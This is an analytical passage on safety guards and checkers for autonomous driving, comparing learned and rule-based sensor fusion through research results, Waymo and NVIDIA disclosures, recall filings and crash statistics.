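Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, put a checker between a finished driving network and the car's controls. The network, TransFuser v6, takes camera, lidar and radar data. The guard adds no trained parts, and applies five rules to the network's commands:

- Don't drive into an obstacle on the planned path.
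- Keep to the speed limit.
- Stop at red lights.
- Yield to pedestrians in or about to enter the car's path.
- Steer less sharply at higher speeds.

The obstacle rule uses a distance formula similar to the one in RSS. The red-light rule calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop at the line, then converts it into a limit on the command u, which runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle:

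u ≤ (√(2bd) − v) / c

Here c is a constant that converts a difference in speed into a command. Suppose the line is 18 meters away, b is 4 m/s² and c is 5 m/s. The highest safe speed is then 12 m/s, so a car moving at 14 m/s must brake with u at −0.4 or lower.

The guard then picks the allowed command closest to the network's proposal:

x* = the allowed x with the smallest ½‖x − x₀‖²

In this formula, x₀ is the proposed pair of values for speed control and steering. Each rule limits only one of the two, so the guard moves each value to the nearest one allowed. If the network proposes 0.6 throttle and a slight left turn, the guard changes the throttle to −0.4 and leaves the steering unchanged. If several rules apply, the guard uses the strictest limit.

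The researchers tested the guard in the CARLA simulator on 100 pairs of short routes. Each pair has the same hazard on the same road, once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones. The table shows the percentage of routes with each infraction.

| Infraction | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 15.0 | 7.7 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 4.7 | 3.3 |
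| Driving too slowly | 72.3 | 92.0 |

With unfamiliar objects, the share of routes completed successfully rose from 70.7% to 81.3%, but the driving score rose only from 79.5 to 80.0. With familiar objects, the driving score fell from 90.2 to 86.7. The guard can only make a command more cautious, so it causes a delay whenever it intervenes in driving that was already safe.

The researchers ran only the guarded version themselves and took the scores without the guard from a public leaderboard. Both versions used the same network, but differences between test runs could account for some of the change. The halving of pedestrian collisions is hard to dismiss as run-to-run variation, but the 1.4-point drop in vehicle collisions is less convincing.

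### What Waymo and NVIDIA disclose

Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued for a checker in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He said even the best AI models still hallucinate, and a car can't reload and try again after a mistake.

Waymo says its foundation model has a "World Decoder" that receives the outputs of the sensor fusion encoder and the vision-language model. The decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. It also produces signals for validating that trajectory.

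Waymo calls its onboard validation layer independent, but if the layer relies on signals from the decoder that generated the trajectory, one error could affect both the trajectory and the check. The layer is also partly AI, so the usual argument for Simplex, that engineers can fully verify the simple part, applies at most to the layer's fixed rules. In its two accounts, Waymo does not specify whether the layer processes sensor data by itself, what the car does after a rejection, or how often the layer rejects a safe trajectory.

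NVIDIA's design is closer to Simplex. It pairs a conventional safety-certified system with a learned driving model, Alpamayo. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the pair provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

In a keynote speech, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler system when it is "not very confident", according to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push*.

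Confidence is a weaker basis for switching than the recoverable region, because a network can have high confidence in a wrong output. NVIDIA's evaluator may use more than confidence, but the company's public descriptions don't include a switching formula, how often the car switches, or which system prevails if both are confident but disagree.

The first car with this software on US roads, the Mercedes-Benz CLA, has a level 2 system, so a human driver is the last check. The CLA was the best performer of 2025 in Euro NCAP's safety ratings, but those ratings cover functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping, so they don't show that the evaluator switches at the right time.

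### When the checker shares the model's errors

A checker can only prevent a collision with an object it has data about. If the fusion network discards the lidar detection of the pedestrian in the cold-morning example, a checker that relies on the network's list of objects has no data about the pedestrian either. It never calculates the RSS distance to the pedestrian, so the car passes every check at full speed.

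Such a checker is still useful, because the planners that Xiong and colleagues tested had detected the object in most of their collisions. The other collisions are a serious gap, because they include cases where a sensor conflict has removed a person from the car's model of the road.

A checker can also take wrong predictions from the model it checks. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate several versions of a learned planner's trajectory and reject any that would hit a road user who follows the path the planner predicts. Removing this check raised collisions from 10 to 17 on 36 simulated routes. But if the planner predicts that a cyclist will go straight and the cyclist turns, the check may approve a trajectory that leads to a crash.

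Checking more possible paths makes the car more cautious. When the researchers required trajectories to avoid every path with at least a 10% probability, the share of cases with no acceptable trajectory rose from 11.2% to 22.6%. They therefore checked only the most likely path and added a separate limit based on radar.

### When the checker has its own sensors

A checker with its own sensor data can catch an object that the learned model has missed, but it may also brake for one that isn't there. With the losses used earlier, a needless hard stop adds a loss of 10, and preventing a collision avoids a loss of 990 after subtracting the loss from braking. The checker is therefore worth having only if it makes fewer than 99 needless stops for each collision it prevents.

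As the learned model improves, the checker must make fewer needless stops. If the model alone would cause one collision in 10,000 hours, a checker that prevented all of them could make about one needless stop every 100 hours and still do more good than harm. If the model would cause one collision in a million hours, the checker could make only about one needless stop every 10,000 hours. A checker that clearly improved an early model could therefore make a later one worse.

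Engineers may turn a checker off to avoid the risk of conflicting commands. Uber's test car in Tempe came with Volvo's emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it whenever its self-driving software was in control. The car then had no separate system that could brake during Uber's one-second delay.

One way to reduce the harm from false detections is to respond gradually. The radar limit in Hu, Wang and colleagues' system allows only speeds that satisfy

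0.4v + v²/8 ≤ d − 2

where d is the distance to the nearest radar echo that the car is approaching. This allows for a 0.4-second delay, braking at 4 m/s² and a 2-meter margin. An echo 30 meters ahead limits the car to about 48 km/h, and one 15 meters ahead limits it to about 31 km/h. A false echo that soon disappears therefore costs a little speed instead of an emergency stop. The system also has a rule for full emergency braking, which requires the danger to persist over several readings.

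In simulation, removing this limit and the related braking changes raised collisions from 10 to 16 on the same 36 routes, while the number of completed routes stayed at 22. The test doesn't show how often the extra radar would make the car slow for bridges and signs on real roads.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues address the same concern with a guard that ignores radar echoes outside a corridor around the planned path, so the car doesn't brake for vehicles parked at the curb. The corridor narrows when the network is steering around an obstacle. In one test, the network accelerated toward a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard's radar check stopped the car. An overhead bridge would be harder to handle, because it crosses the planned path and a coarse radar may mistake it for an obstacle.

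The researchers also argue that benchmarks should count a cautious stop separately from a collision. That is fair when a car waits for a gap in traffic that never comes. But their guard also stopped a car after the network had steered it into the oncoming lane, because the guard can change a command but cannot plan a path. On a real road, an approaching driver might not be able to stop in time. A second planner, like the one in Mosaic, could offer a path back to the correct lane.

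## Does learned fusion fail more dangerously?

A car may ignore a correct lidar detection because a trained network gave it too little weight, or because a written rule told the car to follow the camera. A pedestrian in its path is in the same danger either way. Comparing the two approaches means measuring four things:

1. how often the system chooses a bad action when its sources conflict
2. how much harm the bad action does
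3. how often a warning comes early enough to prevent the harm
4. whether engineers can find the fault and repair it for good

The first three combine into one formula:

expected loss per conflict = f × s × (1 − w)

The expected loss per conflict is f × s × (1 − w), where f is the share of conflicts that lead to a bad action, s is the average loss from one, and w is the share of these failures in which a warning prevents the harm. Suppose s is 100. If a rule-based system fails in 4% of conflicts and warnings prevent harm in half of those failures, its expected loss is 0.04 × 100 × 0.5 = 2. If a network fails in 2% of conflicts and warnings prevent harm in 10% of those failures, its expected loss is 0.02 × 100 × 0.9 = 1.8. The network fails half as often, but its expected loss is only 10% lower. If engineers then repair the rules so that they fail in 3% of conflicts, the rule-based system's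 expected loss falls to 1.5, making it safer than the network.

### The case for each side

The best argument for engineered arbitration is that people can predict what it will do. For example, taking the median of sensor readings limits how much harm one bad sensor can do. After a failure, investigators can identify the faulty step, as they did for Qantas flight 72. Neural networks rarely offer either advantage. Several detectors trained on clean data found nothing without their lidar, and researchers discovered this only by removing it.

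The best argument for learned fusion is that it can use information that rules leave out. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) points out that a traditional detector usually passes on only a box and a label for each object. Much of the information lost could help identify the person-sized object that only the lidar detects on a cold morning. A car may have just pulled away from the spot, the object's outline may change from scan to scan, and the image may be slightly blurred there. None of these cues proves that the object is vapor, but a network with enough examples could learn how to weigh them together, while an engineer would have to write a rule for each cue and each combination.

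Both arguments depend on someone having foreseen the situation. Airbus did not foresee the spikes on flight 72, and a network has the same problem with situations missing from its training. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) compared several learned fusion methods using the same training data and simulated sensor losses. The best one beat its closest competitor by 2.2 points of mAP without lidar and by 3.2 without cameras. The mix of simulated losses could matter far more. One unbalanced mix left the detector with an mAP of only 5.2 without lidar. A failure rate measured for one network is therefore weak evidence about learned fusion in general.

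### Rules and a network with the same detections

A fair test gives both approaches the same evidence. Look (2026) did this for planning in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*. Look kept the perception part of the driving network UniAD unchanged and replaced only its learned planner, using each of 16 textbook planners in turn. Each one combined one of four ways to find a path with one of four ways to choose the car's movements along it.

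The main test ran in closed loop in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from recorded drives and adds other cars. It has 436 scenarios, and scores run from 0 to 100. Nine textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's planner and seven scored lower. The best one scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's. It searches for a path that a car could physically steer around stationary obstacles, then adjusts speed and position to avoid the predicted positions of moving cars.

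| Added car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Driving the same way | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| Steering at the self-driving car | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |

UniAD's learned planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same detections, so the learned planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the test can't show whether perception or planning was to blame.

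The result does not favor rules in general. The 16 textbook planners averaged about 33.5, barely more than UniAD's planner, and a newer learned system called WA-JEPA scored 44.9 on the same scenarios with its own perception. The rules also gave no advantage when another car steered at the self-driving car, because they relied on UniAD's predictions, which did not include that turn.

UniAD used only cameras in this test, with no lidar to contradict them, so the study compares ways of acting on evidence, not ways of combining sensors. The comparison still matters because most of the collisions in Xiong and colleagues' tests involved objects the planner had already detected.

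Mixed designs did well in a related test. On a hard set of nuPlan scenarios where other traffic reacts, a learned planner scored 69.2 alone and 82.0 with rule-based refinement. Look's best textbook planner scored 79.3. This fits Mosaic's results, in which a rule-based verifier prevented collisions by both a learned planner and a rule-based one.

### Damaged sensor data on a real street

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) tested two systems on a full-size Volkswagen. One was a small network that turned camera images directly into steering commands. The other was a modular system that grouped lidar points into objects by a geometric rule, then planned a path around them. The car drove at 20 km/h along a public street with three curves and parked cars partly in its lane, while software altered the live sensor data.

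The researchers tested each fault at its highest severity first and lowered the severity after every failure. By a count of their results, 15 of 36 camera faults made the network fail at some severity, and 16 of 20 lidar faults made the modular system fail. Six of the lidar faults caused failures even at the mildest setting, but none of the camera faults did.

They also failed differently. Some camera faults made the network swing the steering so wildly at the start that the researchers could not begin the run, but such a failure is at least obvious before the car has gone anywhere. The lidar runs began normally, and most failures ended in collisions. The modular system still detected at least 94% of nearby vehicles on average in the runs it completed, but it sometimes lost a vehicle for a few frames, which may be long enough to cause a crash.

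The comparison is too uneven to show that the engineered system was more dangerous. The two systems had different faults, different sensors and slightly different routes, and there is no common scale for comparing the severity of a blurred image with that of a tilted lidar. The network had also trained on the same street. Neither system combined camera and lidar data, so the tests do not show how either approach resolves a disagreement between sensors.

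The study offers better evidence about repair. The researchers retrained the network on images with simulated faults, then drove both versions with mud on the windshield, raindrops, glare and a wet road. The retrained network completed all 12 runs and the original completed one, even though the simulated faults did not closely match the real conditions. So engineers can sometimes repair a network without finding which part was at fault.

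That is an advantage when a problem has many small causes, but 12 successful runs on a familiar street don't guarantee that the next will succeed. Airbus could redesign its rule so that wrong data from any one unit no longer affected it, whereas retraining can make a failure rarer, but engineers need new tests to measure by how much.

Tests on recorded data are a poor substitute for driving. The camera network's error on recordings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with its failure rate on the street, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. None of the five faults that caused the largest errors on recordings was among the five with the highest failure rates on the street. One blur filter hardly changed the steering predictions on recordings but led to a collision after the car had completed 96% of its route.

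### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested learned and engineered fusion systems on the same sensor conflicts in otherwise identical cars. Kapse also describes a lack of studies that directly compare the two architectures.

The closest match to this question is *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026), which reports tests of a modular and an end-to-end system that lost camera frames. The software ran on real car computers connected to a simulator. When 10% of the frames were missing, the modular system completed 88.75% of sharp turns and the end-to-end system 84.60%.

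This small gap is weak evidence for engineered designs. The modular system used trained networks for both perception and planning, and both systems relied on cameras alone. The end-to-end system was a simple lane-keeping network rather than a modern driving model. The maneuver affected the success rate far more than the design did, since the modular system's rate fell to 54.58% when it had to overtake.

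Other studies test either rule-based or learned fusion, but not both. FADE injected faults into Apollo, which combines its sensors mostly by written rules, while Tao and colleagues compared their variance-guided network only with other networks. The two studies used different faults and scores, so their results can't be meaningfully compared.

Look's method of swapping one component would also work for fusion. Researchers could feed the same camera and lidar detections to Apollo's written rules and to a trained fusion network, using the same planner with both. They could then add glare, exhaust plumes, mirror reflections and outdated maps at realistic rates, and measure f, s and w for each version. They could also test a second network trained with such conflicts to see how much of any difference comes from the training.

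New tools make such a test easier. Possenti and colleagues found that earlier work barely covered combined faults, and they offer 94 fault simulations for cameras, lidar and radar, with graded severities. But many of the hardest conflicts involve no sensor fault. To test a conflict over an exhaust plume, for example, researchers would have to add the plume to the scene.

### What failed in real incidents

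Real crashes and other incidents involve true conflicts, but the public often can't tell which kind of component failed.

| Incident | Sources in conflict | What failed | Kind of component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas flight 72, 2008 | One angle-of-attack unit and two others | Rule for combining the readings | Engineered |
| Uber crash in Tempe, 2018 | Changing classifications of the same object | Rules that dropped past positions and delayed braking | Engineered |
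| Waymo gates and chains, 2022–2024 | Not stated | Detection or response | Undisclosed |
| Cruise dragging, 2023 | Last tracked position, side camera and wheel slip | Collision classification and decision to pull over | Undisclosed |
| Tesla visibility crashes, from 2023 | None; cameras only | Detector for poor visibility (suspected) | Undisclosed |
| Waymo towed truck, 2023 | Direction the truck faced and direction it moved | Motion prediction | Undisclosed |
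| Waymo utility pole, 2024 | Map and detected pole | Map and damage score | Map error; score undisclosed |
| Waymo school buses, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Undisclosed |
| San Francisco power cut, 2025 | Dark signals and the usual expectation of working ones | Procedure for asking remote staff | Engineered |
| Waymo flooded lanes, 2026 | Detected water and planned route | Decision to slow but not stop | Undisclosed |
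| Waymo freeway roadworks, 2026 | Closure signs or cones and other hazards | Recognition, priorities or both | Undisclosed |

Three of the 11 rows list an engineered component, and none lists a learned one. This does not mean learned components are safer. Government investigators studied the Qantas and Uber software in detail, and a written rule is easy to identify once someone has access to it. Most of the rows where the component is undisclosed come from companies' own recall filings.

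The Tesla crashes probably involved a failure in a learned component, because Tesla's driving software relies on neural networks and it lost track of the vehicles ahead or never detected them. But NHTSA suspects a defect in the detector that should have warned the driver, and the public record does not show whether that detector is also a neural network.

### What a recall filing leaves out

On December 11, 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup was at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both crashes to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led the software to predict the pickup's movement incorrectly.

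A learned network or a written rule could have caused this mistake. A network trained on ordinary traffic might predict that a vehicle will move the way it faces, and an engineer might have written the same assumption into a formula. Engineers could have tested either one with a vehicle that moves backwards for a long time, but the repairs would differ. They would train the network on examples of towed vehicles, or change the formula to give more weight to measured movement.

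Waymo's formal filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, leaves the question open because its field for the cause contains only "NR", for "not reported". NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall lists 444 vehicles and gives the component as software.

The second crash also shows why a rare failure can still matter in a fleet. Two human drivers might react differently to the same odd sight, but cars with the same software may repeat a mistake until someone changes the software or removes the hazard. This is true whether the software uses rules or networks.

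Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, reveals even less about the cause. It attributes the collisions to the way the software either detected the barriers or reacted to them, which includes nearly everything between the sensors and the brakes. The lidar may have received too few echoes from a thin chain, the fusion network may have discarded them, or a planner may have treated the chain as harmless.

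NHTSA had cited seven such collisions, and Waymo reported nine more. None caused an injury. Even with 16 examples, the cause field again contains "NR", and NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025) identifies the component only as "software".

Waymo's filings on the utility pole, school buses, flooded lanes and freeway roadworks also give no cause in that field, though their descriptions sometimes help a little. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. The error therefore came after detection, but Waymo doesn't say whether a network or a rule made the car keep going. Regulators could fix much of this by requiring companies to name the failed component and say whether they had trained it.

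### Do the repairs last?

Recalls can at least show whether a problem comes back. On November 17, 2025, Waymo finished installing a fix for cars that passed stopped school buses. Nearly a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

Waymo's problems with closed freeway lanes have also persisted. In November 2026, months after Waymo updated its software for construction zones, California barred the company's cars from freeways. The state said three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later, Waymo issued another recall for closed freeway lanes, according to Sinkewicz (2026), *Waymo issues double safety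 recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. Waymo said this problem had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still working on a remedy.

A recall on the same day dealt with cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's whole driverless fleet.

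These cases are a reason not to trust a repair that has passed only the company's own tests. They would be evidence against learned fusion only if the repaired parts were neural networks, and the filings do not disclose whether they were. They also do not show that the first repairs were useless, because the fleet grew and the cars may have met different kinds of closure.

### What fleet crash data can show

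Waymo describes its current sensor fusion as a trained encoder, so its crash record is relevant to whether learned fusion can be safe enough for public roads. The company reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over more than 220 million miles through March 2026 (quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*, 2026). Waymo says its paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, found substantially fewer crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users.

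Independent researchers found a smaller but still large advantage for Waymo. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Eric Teoh and colleagues at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would report them to the police. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

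The advantage varied by city. Collision Repair Mag gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin. The Austin figure means little, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers, at their overall rate, would have about two crashes over that distance. The study also excluded freeways, where Waymo has since had a lot of trouble with roadworks.

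In the IIHS study, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers. Frequent hard braking for exhaust plumes or reflections should raise that rate, so any false braking was not frequent or severe enough to outweigh the system's other advantages. But the reduction was smaller than the 68% for crashes overall, so unnecessary braking could still have contributed to some of the rear-end crashes.

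*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares types of crash instead of crash rates, so it can include companies that do not publish their mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. The share of single-vehicle crashes among driverless crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share among human drivers' crashes.

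The crash reports behind such studies are a poor guide to why a car failed. Companies write the descriptions themselves. When Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions, it identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only seven of the 26 crashes where the reports' contact-point data showed that it was. None of the fields in Jang's analysis records whether the sensors disagreed or which one the software followed.

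All these figures describe whole systems, and Waymo's cars also have detailed maps, a validation layer, remote staff and limits on where they drive. Their record is good evidence that a system with learned fusion can be much safer than human drivers, although the cars in the IIHS study may have used older software than the encoder Waymo now describes. We can't tell from this record whether the same cars would be safer with written fusion rules.

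Even a large difference between the two kinds of fusion could be missed in such data. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. If sensor conflicts caused a tenth of those crashes, and a different fusion method would have caused twice as many crashes of that kind, the total would have risen only to about 70. Chance alone typically moves a count of this size by about eight.
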